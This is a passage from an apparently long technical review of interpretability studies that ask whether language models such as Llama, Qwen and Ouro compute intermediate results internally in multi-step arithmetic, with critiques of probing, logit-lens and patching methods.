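The way the full model uses its heads makes this less likely. If the last token normally got the 62 from the position of the 20, it wouldn't need a head to fetch the 42. When the team repeated the removal of heads in the full model, the same five heads remained for A + B + C after 59 removals, including the one that attends to the first number, and accuracy was 98.8%. With four heads left, accuracy was 90.6%, and the least damaging further removal, that of head 1 in layer 16, lowered it to 54.8%. Removing the head for the first number instead would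 have done at least as much damage, so the full model also seems to fetch the first number from that number's position.

The logit lens gave similar results for the two versions of the model, with the right answer among the top three tokens from around layer 24. Mamidanna and colleagues take this as evidence that the restricted model isn't using a different shortcut. This evidence is weaker than that from the heads, because two different ways of calculating 47 could look alike once 47 has appeared.

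Swapping a single state would be a more direct test. One could take the state at the token 20 from a run on 10 + 20 − 15 and put it into the run on 42 + 20 − 15 just before layer 15. If the last token receives only the number 20 from that position, the answer should stay at 47. If it receives a finished sum, that sum should be 30 instead of 62, and the answer should move towards 15.

### One step or several at the last token

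Even with all calculation confined to the last token, the model could still work in several steps. After the numbers reach that token, the model still has all its remaining MLP layers, and the right answer doesn't show in the logit lens until around layer 24. One of these layers could produce the 62, and a later one could subtract the 15. The model may have fewer layers for this than the lens suggests, because in two-number sums Yan could read the sum with a probe several layers before the lens showed it.

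Mamidanna and colleagues used the lens only to look for the final answer. They could also have looked for the partial result, 62, which has its own token in Llama 3. Because they didn't, their data fit either a calculation in two steps or one that adds 42, 20 and −15 at once. Their statement that the findings suggest a lack of steps across layers goes further than the experiment allows. In Qwen2.5, an intermediate result appeared before the final one at the last token for some forms of expression but not for others.

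In a closely related task, Llama-3.1-8B does seem to take two steps at the last token. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave it sentences about a conference that lasts from January 13 to March 13, "the same time as between May 13 and", where the next word should be "July". If A, B and C are the three months given and D is the answer, then

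D = C + (B − A), counted around a cycle of 12

which is the same arithmetic as a three-number expression with one minus sign. The model's first choice was right in 62% of cases, and the right month was among its top three in 85%.

They ran the model on all combinations of months and split the last token's state into parts that depend on one month, on two months jointly, or on all three. In the middle layers, the part for A and B was organized by the interval B − A, and removing it did the most damage in layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the damage came instead from removing the part for all three months, which was by then organized by the answer. Removing the A and B part in layer 15 also kept the three-month part from forming later. When they changed the interval in layers 15 to 17, the model favoured a month shifted by the same amount, so the model uses the interval to get the answer.

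The parts for the other two pairs of months were also neatly organized by their differences, but removing them barely changed the answers. A researcher who used only a probe could easily have mistaken them for steps in the calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Arithmetic in the Wild* for "six months after August" in the same model. When they moved part of the state at layer 18 into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or 114. It produced one of the two expected numbers in over 60% of the examples and never produced a month. The model therefore seems to calculate 14 before converting it to February. But as with Patchscopes, the layers after the swap could have done some of the adding.

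Both tasks encourage a model to work in two steps more than 42 + 20 − 15 does. The conference sentence describes an interval that the model then has to apply, and a 14 has to be converted because there is no fourteenth month. A plain sum of three signed numbers doesn't need an intermediate result. These results show that a Llama model can carry out successive steps at the last token within a few layers, but not whether it does so for A + B − C.

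### A comparison with two-hop facts

Mamidanna and colleagues contrast their result with that of *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Biran's team excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes to look for both names at two positions, the end of "Imagine" and the last token.

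In LLaMA 3 8B, researchers could read "John Lennon" or its equivalent at the first of these positions in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly, starting at layer 9 on average. They could read the final answer at the last token in 74% of them, starting on average between layers 13 and 14. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, that name appeared about three layers later, perhaps too late for the layers that store the second fact to use it.

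Feeding a state from a higher layer back into a lower one, to make up for this delay, corrected 39% of the failed questions when done at "Imagine" and 47% when done at the last token. A question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, so these figures assume the best choice of layers for each question.

In two-hop questions, the first step seems to happen at an earlier token, but in A + B + C it doesn't need to. One difference is that the model can look up the performer of "Imagine" in its own parameters as soon as it has read the title. To add 42 and 20 early in 42 + 20 − 15, it first has to copy information about the 42 to the 20's token, and the sum could be useless if the next operator turned out to be a multiplication.

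Mamidanna and colleagues also suggest that the calculation happens late because training rewards a model for predicting the next token at every position, which may leave it no capacity to prepare for later tokens. That can't be the whole reason if Biran and colleagues are right, since LLaMA 3 8B had the same kind of training and apparently works out "John Lennon" before it has to use the name.

But the two experiments test different things. Biran and colleagues mostly show which names they can read in a normal run, while *All for One* shows what a model can do without. Biran's team also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token, but this can spoil the answer whether that position holds "John Lennon" or just the song's title, so it can't show which one is there. Blocking layers 15 and 16 likewise can't distinguish a 62 from a 20. For a fair comparison, one could apply CAMA to the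 song question, averaging the state at "Imagine" over prompts that ask for its performer, release date or record label. If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", it wouldn't need to find the performer at that position either.

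## Brackets and order of operations in Llama-3.2-3B

Mamidanna and colleagues used only plus and minus signs in their three-number expressions, so working from left to right always gave the right answer. In 2 + 3 × 3, multiplication comes first, so the answer is 2 + 9 = 11, but working from left to right would give 5 × 3 = 15. In a short workshop paper, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for this rule inside the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They later extended the paper with further ablations.

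### The expressions

Each expression has three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators, one of them + or − and the other × or ÷. For + and ×, there are six arrangements: a + b × c, a × b + c, and the four versions with brackets around one of the operations.

The team kept the 8,547 expressions in which every value is a whole number. They describe all the values as positive, but the total is 8,547 only if it includes expressions with results of zero, such as (3 − 3) × 2. The model got 4,401 of the expressions (51%) right, and the team analysed only those.

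Restricting the analysis to correct answers prevents a comparison with wrong ones. If an intermediate result appears just as often before a wrong answer, its presence doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

Small numbers are useful here because they keep every intermediate result to a single token, as the largest possible value is (9 + 9) × 9 = 162. In the experiments on Qwen2.5, most intermediate results take more than one token.

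### Looking for the 9 before the 11

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and looked for the intermediate result, either as a number or as a word such as "nine". They report that it was the top token in 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts (63.6%). It appeared in layers 16 to 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so this peak is about two thirds of the way through the model, roughly where intermediate results appeared in Qwen2.5-14B.

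The paper is unclear about what counts as an appearance. The results section refers to the top token, but the methods section describes checking whether the value was among the top ten, which is a much easier test to pass. When a model is about to write 11, many of its top ten tokens may be numbers, and 9 could be among them just because it is close to 11.

The detections in layer 27 suggest that this matters. Layer 27 is the last layer, so the lens reading after it is the model's prediction, and when the model answers correctly, the top token is the answer. An intermediate result can therefore be the top token there only if it equals the answer. If the detected results differ from the answer, the team must have counted lower-ranked tokens or taken the reading before the layer was complete.

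With numbers this small, such coincidences are common. In 2 + 3 × 1, the intermediate result 3 is already in the question, and in (2 + 3) × 1, the intermediate result is also the answer. Of the 8,547 expressions, 2,683 (31%) have an intermediate result that equals one of the three numbers or the answer, including 670 where it equals the answer. The share could be higher among the 4,401 prompts that the model got right, since multiplying by 1 is easy. Coincidences can't explain all 2,799 detections, but excluding these expressions would have been simple and made the percentage more reliable.

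Another useful baseline would be the intermediate value that the wrong order produces. If the model multiplies first in 2 + 3 × 3, the lens should show a 9 much more often than a 5 (2 + 3). If both appeared about equally often, the 9 would be weak evidence for that order.

### After the MLP

The team also checked where in the layer the intermediate result became the top token. In every case, this happened only after the MLP, not after attention, which agrees with what Baeumel and colleagues found for two-number sums in GPT-NeoX-20B.

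The lack of detections after attention in Llama-3.2-3B also makes it less likely that many of the detections were numbers copied from the question. In GPT-NeoX-20B, such copies appeared as top tokens after attention, so at least some should have appeared there in Llama-3.2-3B too. The comparison is across two different models, though, and it doesn't rule out coincidences where an intermediate result equals the answer.

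However, the MLP may not have computed the value in that layer. If 9 was already the second-ranked token, a small increase in its score from the MLP would be enough to put it first. Finding out where the 9 comes from would also require tracking its score through the earlier layers.

### A value that appears too early

The lens can miss values, so the team also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result from the states. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. R² was already high after layer 0, long before the lens showed anything, and the team concluded that the intermediate result is linearly encoded from that layer on.

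It would be surprising if one layer had already done the arithmetic. For a sum or a difference, the probe could do the arithmetic itself. It can't multiply, but for numbers from 1 to 9 it can come close:

a × b ≈ 5a + 5b − 25

This formula multiplies incorrectly, giving 5 for 3 × 3 and −15 for 1 × 1, but it still accounts for 88% of the variation over all 81 products. R² can therefore be high even if the state contains none of the products.

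The random-label control from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) wouldn't reveal this problem. A probe that calculates the value from the two numbers would do well on the real values and badly on random ones, just like a probe that reads a finished result. The problem also isn't limited to small numbers. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, every token the researchers varied, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last token, so a probe there may be reading the inputs.

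*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports almost the opposite result. Linear probes did poorly at reading arithmetic results, and other kinds of probe did well only in deeper layers. The results may differ because that study counted how often a probe gave the right number, and a probe can have a high R² while rarely being exactly right.

If a single early probe covered all six arrangements, it also had to select the right two numbers, so the states would have to contain information that helped it do so. This would be evidence of parsing, but not of calculation.

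### First or second?

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether the model should apply an operator first or second, using the states at that operator just before and just after the attention in layer 0. They report 100% accuracy on the test set and conclude that the model represents precedence.

A perfect score is suspicious here because a position can't attend to later tokens. The table shows how much of each expression is available at its first operator.

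| Expression | Available at the first operator | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 × 4 | 2 + | second |
| 2 + (3 × 4) | 2 + | second |
| (2 + 3) × 4 | (2 + | first |
| 2 × 3 + 4 | 2 × | first |
| 2 × (3 + 4) | 2 × | second |
| (2 × 3) + 4 | (2 × | first |

The text up to and including the "×" is the same in 2 × 3 + 4 and 2 × (3 + 4), so the model's state there is identical in every layer. The correct labels differ, so no probe of that state can get both right. The probe can score 100% only if its data left out at least one of these two arrangements. The team's examples for this probe, (2 + 3) × 4 and (2 × 3) + 4, both have brackets.

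If all the expressions had brackets, the probe would only have to detect whether a bracket is open, because the operator inside the brackets always comes first. If none had brackets, the sign alone would be enough, because × and ÷ always come before + and −. In either case, the probe could score 100% even if the model had no general representation of precedence.

The random split into training and test data causes another problem. The state at the first operator depends only on the first number, the operator and whether a bracket comes before them, so there are at most 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 states. Thousands of prompts share these states, so nearly all of the test examples for the first operator also appear in the training data. Random labels would be a good control here, because a probe that can memorize 72 states would do well on those too.

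*Excess Separability* (2026), a study on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, uses a second control that would fit this case even better. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. For precedence, that classifier would get only the sign, its position and the brackets. The probe would be interesting if it beat this classifier, but it couldn't if the classifier scored 100%.

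The team also plotted the operators' states in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors close together. Operators with the same position and the same place in the order of operations formed clusters after the attention in layer 0, but not before it. The plot couldn't have separated plus signs earlier, because every "+" has the same vector until attention adds context. The clusters show that context reaches the operator, and this context probably includes the brackets.

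### Removing the first attention layer

In the extended version, removing the attention in layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong. This layer is necessary for arithmetic, but probably also for almost any other task, because each token first receives information about the surrounding text there.

Models show the same dependence when they process ordinary text. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed attention from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and tested the model on text such as books and news. Removing it from the first layer worsened predictions far more than removing it from any later layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that several model families kept 72% to 95% of their next-token prediction accuracy when researchers deleted or swapped layers, and that changes to the early and final layers did the most damage.

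The specific wrong answers would be more informative than how many there are. If layer 0 matters specifically for the order of operations, the model should now often answer 2 + 3 × 3 with 15, the left-to-right result, and still get 2 + 3 right. If it gives many different numbers, or no numbers at all, it has lost much more than the ability to follow the order of operations.

The paper also describes some later layers as important, but the text lists layers 5, 11 and 19, while a figure caption lists 9, 13 and 19. Only layer 19 appears in both lists, so the other four are a poor basis for claims about where parsing takes place.

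### Exchanging parts of two operators

The partial embedding swap is the team's most direct test of precedence. For 2 + 3 × 3, it works like this:

1. Run the model and note the score of 15, the answer that the wrong order would give.
2. Exchange a single entry between the state at the "+" and the state at the "×" in layer 0, and see how much the score of 15 changes. Do this for each entry in turn.
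3. Rank the entries by how much they raised the score.
4. Exchange the top entry, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until 15 becomes the model's first choice.

The ranking uses a simple difference:

contribution of entry e = score of 15 after exchanging e − score of 15 before

(The paper's pseudocode calls the target the "precedence-consistent" answer, which would be 11. The main text makes clear that the target is the left-to-right answer.)

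If a few entries are enough to change the model's top answer, the team take this as evidence that these entries help to encode precedence. They report changing the top answer in "multiple instances" and show two.

Exchanging all the entries before the first attention layer would swap the two signs, giving 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. To get 15, the model must keep the plus and the times where they are but do the addition first. It would be remarkable if a partial exchange made it do this reliably.

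The method can fairly easily give a false success, though, because it searches for whatever raises the score of 15. A state in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 entries, and some of them may raise that score for reasons unrelated to the order of operations. Running the same search for 14, which neither order gives, would show how often it can produce an arbitrary number. The entries should also work on expressions that weren't used to choose them. If the entries found for 2 + 3 × 3 also changed the answer to 3 + 4 × 5 from 23 to 35, they would be much more likely to encode something general about the operators.

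### Evidence of parsing, but not of use

I find early parsing plausible, mainly because several weaker results support it and less because of the perfect probe. Layer 0 brings context to the operators, Yan could read the layout of two-number sums from the early layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an early head in Qwen2.5-14B attends between brackets and operators. But a bracket can come after the operator, so the model sometimes has to work out the order at a later position.

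The evidence that the model uses an intermediate result is weaker. None of these experiments tests whether changing the 9 changes the 11, and the lens showed no intermediate result in 36% of the correctly answered prompts.

Combining the swap with the logit lens would test both claims. If the swap reverses the order of operations in 2 + 3 × 3, the 9 should disappear from the middle layers and a 5 should appear there before the 15. If the 9 stays and the answer still becomes 15, the swap has probably just raised the score of 15.

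## Two-step equations: is the sub-answer computed, or are its inputs only copied?

In a two-step equation, the intermediate result has a name of its own. An example is

a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2; a = ?

where b is 5 and the answer is 6. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used such problems to find out whether a model works out b, which they call a sub-answer, while it reads the question or only while it writes its chain of thought.

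### Probes at every position

They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three examples worked out in a fixed chain of thought, which for this problem would be "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, b = 5, a = 1 + b, a = 1 + 5, a = 6". Every value was a single digit, and most of the models got almost every problem right.

The team trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No expression, such as 3 + 2, occurred in both sets, so a probe couldn't just memorize that 3 + 2 is 5. They count a variable v as available from the first position t at which the probe for at least one layer l is right more than 90% of the time:

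t\*(v) = min { t : max over l of accuracy(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

In Qwen2.5-7B, probes for b reached 90% accuracy only in the equation "b = 5" of the chain of thought, and probes for a only in "a = 6". Within the question, the highest probe accuracy was 50.5% for b and 17.9% for a. The other eight models showed the same order. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute both values while they write the chain of thought.

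The probe finds little sign of a in the question. Its accuracy for a is exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, so it is probably predicting the most common digit every time. The 50.5% for b is harder to interpret, because the model might have computed b in some of the problems, or the probe might be predicting b from the 3 and the 2.

A variant of the task favours the guessing explanation. It adds an equation that the answer doesn't need, such as c = 4 + 5, which the chain in the worked examples skips. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe in the question predicted c correctly almost as often as b (43.7% and 47.7%), and in Qwen2.5-32B slightly more often (64.4% and 62.8%). Kudo and colleagues take the low accuracy for c to mean that the model doesn't compute values it doesn't need. By the same standard, it doesn't compute b at that stage either. The probes seem to detect something that any equation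 leaves in the states.

### What the chain repeats

The team then used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B. They copied states from a run on a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 4 (answer 7) into a run on a = 2 + b, b = 1 + 3 (answer 6), one equation and four layers at a time. States from the later part of the chain often changed the answer to 7, while states from the question had little effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in "a = 1 + 5", replacing the states at "b = 5" changed that number, but replacing those at "b = 3 + 2" didn't. The model therefore seems to read the 5 it has already written instead of adding 3 and 2 again.

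This is good evidence that the written steps matter, but weaker evidence that the model had not computed b before it started writing, because the chain begins by copying both equations, and after that the model no longer needs the question.

Aur Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, showed how much depends on this copying in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint dated November 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. With a shorter chain, "b = 5, a = 6", replacing the state at the end of b's equation in the question changed the value of b that Qwen2.5-7B wrote. This happened in 96% of pairs. With Kudo and colleagues' longer chain, the same replacement from layer 12 on changed the value in none of 40 pairs. So the lack of an effect with the longer chain doesn't show whether the model had already computed b.

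### Direct answers

Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer without writing out any steps, and it got 77.8% of the problems right. Probe accuracy now stayed below 90% everywhere, peaking at 79.2% for b and 80.7% for a. The 90% threshold is too strict here, since a model that gets 22% of the answers wrong can't be expected to hold the right one in 90% of cases.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, had earlier drawn a stronger conclusion about direct answers. Yu gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chains of up to five equations, such as

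E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

and trained linear probes on the last token's state to read each value. The probes found E and A in the later layers, but hardly any of the values between them. The model still solved 99.8% of the three-step problems and 65.2% of the five-step ones. Yu concluded that it doesn't work step by step and may rely on experience to guess the answer.

For comparison, Yu tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that other researchers had trained to leave out its written steps. In that model, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers, so the probes could detect such values at the last token when a model formed them there. On five-step problems, the Mistral model ran out of layers before the last steps, and its accuracy was only 4.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen, though, because Yu compressed Qwen to 4-bit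 precision and averaged its states over pairs of layers to save computation.

Yu also reversed the order of the equations, and Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. Yu takes this to show that unwritten reasoning is fragile, but it could also mean that the intermediate results were at positions Yu didn't probe. In the original order, the model has already read the value of E when it reaches D = E − 5, so it could work out D at once, then C, and so on. In the reversed order, it can't start until it reaches E = 8 at the end. We would expect a large drop if the model normally computes the values as it reads, although an unfamiliar order could also make the problems harder for other reasons.

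### A digit that is present but hard to read

A failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, even at the position the researcher examines. Shalev Merin tested this with the simplest value possible, a digit copied from the question. For each number tested in word problems from GSM8K, there were ten copies of the question that differed only in that number's last digit. Because everything else in these minimal pairs is identical, any difference between the states at the last token must come from that digit.

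Suppose one entry of this state is 400 plus the digit for a question about stickers and 900 plus the digit for one about trains. A probe given 403 from a new question can't distinguish 400 + 3 from 396 + 7. But the average over the ten sticker questions is 404.5, and the average for the trains is 904.5, so subtracting the average turns both 403 and 903 into −1.5, which now always corresponds to the digit 3.

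With this subtraction, probes identified the digit in new questions with average accuracies of 79% to 88% in three models, and 92% to 97% in a fourth. Ordinary probes, which use one version of the question at a time, were right only 12% to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%, because differences between questions obscured the digit. Training them on 45,249 questions raised the best result to only 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

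The problem is smaller when all prompts have the same wording, but it doesn't disappear. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read the last digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. In Kudo and colleagues' format, an ordinary probe read the first digit of b's equation (the 3 in b = 3 + 2) only 59% of the time at the end of the question, where minimal pairs gave 100%. The 90% rule would therefore count that digit as absent.

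The type of probe probably doesn't explain Kudo and colleagues' low figures. They used logistic classifiers, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used the same type to decode the results of written steps with about 92% accuracy.

### Copied or combined

A probe's success is also ambiguous, because the probe may be able to predict the 5 from copies of the 3 and the 2 alone. Shalev Merin's first test measures how well a probe can do this.

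Suppose a state contains only copies of the two digits in b = d₁ + d₂. A linear probe for whether b is odd gives each digit a score, adds the two scores, and classifies b as odd if the total is positive.

| d₁ | d₂ | b | The total must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | negative |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | positive |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | positive |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | negative |

The two rows with an odd b contain each digit once, and so do the two rows with an even b, so both pairs of totals add up to the same number. To get all four rows right, the probe would need that number to be both positive and negative, so it can get at most three right if the digits are only copied. If it gets all four, some part of the network must have combined the digits.

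Shalev Merin uses the term "copy ceiling" for the highest accuracy a probe can reach from copied inputs, and measures it by training the same probe on the digits alone. In the actual experiments, the probe predicts the remainder of b after division by 5 rather than whether b is odd.

### Does the trace follow the operation?

An MLP layer that mixes the 3 and the 2 in some arbitrary way can make both 3 + 2 and 3 − 2 readable without adding or subtracting them. The operation swap therefore compares problems that differ only in the sign, such as b = 3 + 2 and b = 3 − 2. If the state holds b, it should be organized by the sum when the sign is a plus and by the difference when it is a minus.

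After removing the part of the states that copies explain, one measures what share of the remaining variation each combination explains:

D₊ = share(d₁ + d₂) − share(d₁ − d₂), on plus problems

D₋ = share(d₁ − d₂) − share(d₁ + d₂), on minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| State | Plus problems: sum, difference | Minus problems: sum, difference | D₊ | D₋ | I |
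|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours differences | 2%, 6% | 2%, 6% | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Follows the operation | 6%, 2% | 2%, 6% | +4 | +4 | +4 |

A state passes if D₊ and D₋ are both positive, I is reliably above zero, and I is at least 30% of the share that the needed combination explains. Shalev Merin chose the 30% threshold using 420 simulated sets of states that contained copies and arbitrary mixtures but no b. In those sets, I was at most 19% of that share.

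### Changing b and nothing else

To test whether the model uses b, Shalev Merin replaces only the part of the state that represents it, an intervention called a clamp:

new state = h + P(h′ − h)

Here h is the state in a run with b = 3 + 2, and h′ is the state at the same place in a run with b = 3 + 1. P keeps only the directions in which states vary with b. If the model uses b from this state, its answer to a = 1 + b should change from 6 to 5.

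However, these directions overlap with those that represent the copied 2. Replacing them may also turn the 2 into a 1, and the model could then reach 5 from the digits without ever computing b. The clamp therefore leaves out the directions that represent the copies. With the short chain, a clamp that included them changed Qwen2.5-7B's written b in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% for a clamp that left them out.

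### Trying the tests where the answer is known

Tests this strict could miss real intermediate results, so Shalev Merin tried the clamp where the model clearly uses a value. One control used questions of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the model never writes the country. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Where the clamp was applied | Outputs that changed as predicted | Same test with random directions |
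|---|---|---|
| Just before the model writes b in the short chain | 61% | 0% |
| At the written b, which the model needs for a | 81% | 0% |
| At the name of the city, replacing the country | 79% | 0% |
| At the last token of the city question, replacing the country | 0% | 0% |

The first two controls are easy because the model is about to write the value or has just written it. The city question is closer to a direct answer. From layer 12 on, a simple readout at the question's last token identified the country in 92% to 100% of cases, but replacing even the whole state there changed nothing through layer 20. The model used the country information only at the name of the city.

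The control also helps with the two-hop questions that Biran and colleagues studied. Blocking attention had not shown whether the model used the linking fact or only the name in the question. At the city's name, replacing the directions that encoded the country changed the answer, while replacing those that copied the name had no effect. A Qwen model, at least, seems to work out the linking fact early and then use it.

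The first version of the operation swap compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. It failed its control because it didn't detect b even one token before the model wrote it. At that point, the state held so much information about the pair of digits that probes could read almost any function of them, even a random one, with 99% to 100% accuracy. The probes read the sum and the difference equally well, although one of the two values took up much more of the state. Shalev Merin then compared shares of variation instead, and this version passed fresh controls in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The Mistral control replaced one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which didn't count because that model got too many problems wrong.

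The new version gave no clear result three tokens before the model wrote b, so an unclear result doesn't show that b is absent. In small transformers trained from scratch, it detected an intermediate result wherever the value was present, even at positions where the model didn't use it. Only the clamp and the replacement of whole states test whether the model uses a value.

### Is b carried to the answer?

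Shalev Merin applied these tests to direct answers in Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 69% of the problems in this version of the task. At every position tested, the digits were combined beyond the copy ceiling, but the operation swap gave unclear results. The clamp had little effect, but it was a weak test for most of these problems because leaving out the directions for the copies and the answer removed about half or more of the directions for b.

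Replacing whole states gives the clearest results and doesn't require finding the right directions. Five tokens lie between b's equation and the last token: the semicolon, the letter and question mark that ask for a, and the "a" and "=" that begin the answer. If the model computes b at b's equation and passes it through these positions, replacing their states should change the answer.

The pairs of problems had the same answer but different values of b:

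- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so a = 6
- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so a = 6

If the five positions carry only b, putting their states from the second run into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, even though all five states were replaced after every layer. Replacing the state at the changed digit gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

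But this design cannot detect a finished answer carried at those positions, because the replacement swaps one 6 for another and nothing changes. Another experiment therefore used pairs with different answers, such as a = 1 + b with b = 3 + 2 and with b = 3 + 1. In this pair, the replacement would change the answer from 6 to 5 whether the positions carry the value of b, the finished answer or copies of the digits.

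| Replaced states | First digit of b's equation differs | Second digit differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer: the changed digit | 90% | 88% |
| Same answer: the five positions | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Different answers: the changed digit | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Different answers: the five positions | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Different answers: only the "=" | 5.8% | 5.4% |

The 8% result is inconclusive because it falls between the two thresholds Shalev Merin set in advance. A result of 10% or more would count as evidence that the positions carry the value, and one reliably below 2% as evidence that they don't. Most of the effect came from the "=", right before the last token, and it appeared only when the replacement included layer 20 or later. The "=" may hold an early version of the answer in some problems, or it may hold copies of the digits that the last token then uses.

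The five positions don't include the last digit of b's equation, which is the first point where the model has read everything it needs to compute b. In pairs that differed only in the other digit, replacing the state at this last digit gave the predicted answer 6% to 7% of the time. If the model normally computed b at that position and read it from there, this figure should be much higher.

These results suggest that the last token gets most of its information straight from the digits, much as it does in the restricted version of Llama-3-8B. It also gets this information late, since replacing the changed digit's state still altered 40% to 70% of the same-answer pairs after layer 22 of 28, but almost none after layer 23. The model could then add 3 and 2 at the last token and use the 5 in the next few layers. With single digits, it could also have memorized the answer for each combination of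 the three numbers. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

They do support part of Kudo and colleagues' conclusion: without a chain of thought, the model doesn't compute b early and carry it to the answer on its own. The support comes from patching, not from the low accuracy of their probes, and covers only problems that one of their nine models solved. Shalev Merin couldn't determine whether, with a chain of thought, the model already had b before it began to write.

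### More passes through the same layers

The logit lens showed no intermediate results in Huginn, a looped model, and Huginn solved only about 5% of GSM8K problems with direct answers. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, which might give it more room for unwritten steps. It could work out one step in the first pass and the next step in the second. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn as having four blocks that it repeats r times, with two blocks before and two after, so each token passes through 4r + 4 blocks, or 132 for 32 repetitions.

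Ouro runs its layers up to four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built it, report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that its 1.4-billion-parameter version solves 78.9% of GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for a Qwen3 model almost three times its size. When Ouro answered 200 of these problems without written working, Shalev Merin measured 6.5% accuracy after one pass, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain comes from the second pass, which also improves Ouro's results on tests without any arithmetic. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, likewise found that the quality of a finished answer became readable mostly in the second pass. Ouro therefore doesn't seem to do one arithmetic step per pass.

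To look for an intermediate result directly, Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The intermediate result is 60 and the answer is 47. The operation swap gave a positive result just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer. In problems with an addition, the sum of the first two numbers explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and their difference explained 0.4%. In matching problems with a subtraction, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%.

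The effect is tiny, and it has another possible explanation. The last digit of 60 is also the last digit of 47 + 13, so no probe can distinguish a state that contains the 60 from one that contains the answer, 47, and adds the 13 back. The clamp didn't settle the question either. Replacing the directions for the intermediate result changed the last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions.

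Ouro also showed no clear sign of a running total at the end of the sentence about the 30 extra stickers. Replacing the states there changed almost no answers, while replacing the state at the second number changed 91%. Ouro seems to retrieve that number directly when it uses it, much like Qwen.

### Which earlier results this affects

Yu's conclusion that Qwen2.5-72B doesn't compute intermediate steps is now doubtful, because it depends on probes failing at a single position. The early probe that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded, but they had no copy ceiling to compare it with.

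Li and colleagues read Qwen2.5-14B with Patchscopes and the logit lens, not trained probes, so the figures for hard-to-read digits don't apply directly to their readings. But their knockouts also disturbed the original numbers, which can cause a large error. When Shalev Merin clamped the copied digit in place, most of the apparent effect of b disappeared. Nobody has applied the operation swap to the types of expression in which Li and colleagues saw an intermediate result rise and fall. The tests so far also leave out brackets and intermediate results with several digits.

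The evidence for a computed sub-answer is stronger for the calculation with months in Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues changed the interval in a part of the model's state that depends on two months jointly, so copies of single months can't explain the effect on the answer. Their experiment therefore gives evidence that the model both forms a combined value and uses it, which no experiment has yet done for direct answers to two-step equations.

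## Unwritten steps in larger models and across filler tokens

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards and often get direct answers wrong. A larger model might be able to compute steps that a small one skips, or it might have memorized more results. Two studies from 2026 looked for unwritten steps in much larger models, one with ordinary prompts and the other with prompts that give the model extra tokens to work with.

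### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, whose sizes aren't public. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what an internal state makes the model likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

If we change the state at one position slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final states at that position and all later ones. For small changes, the shift is roughly proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 ordinary texts:

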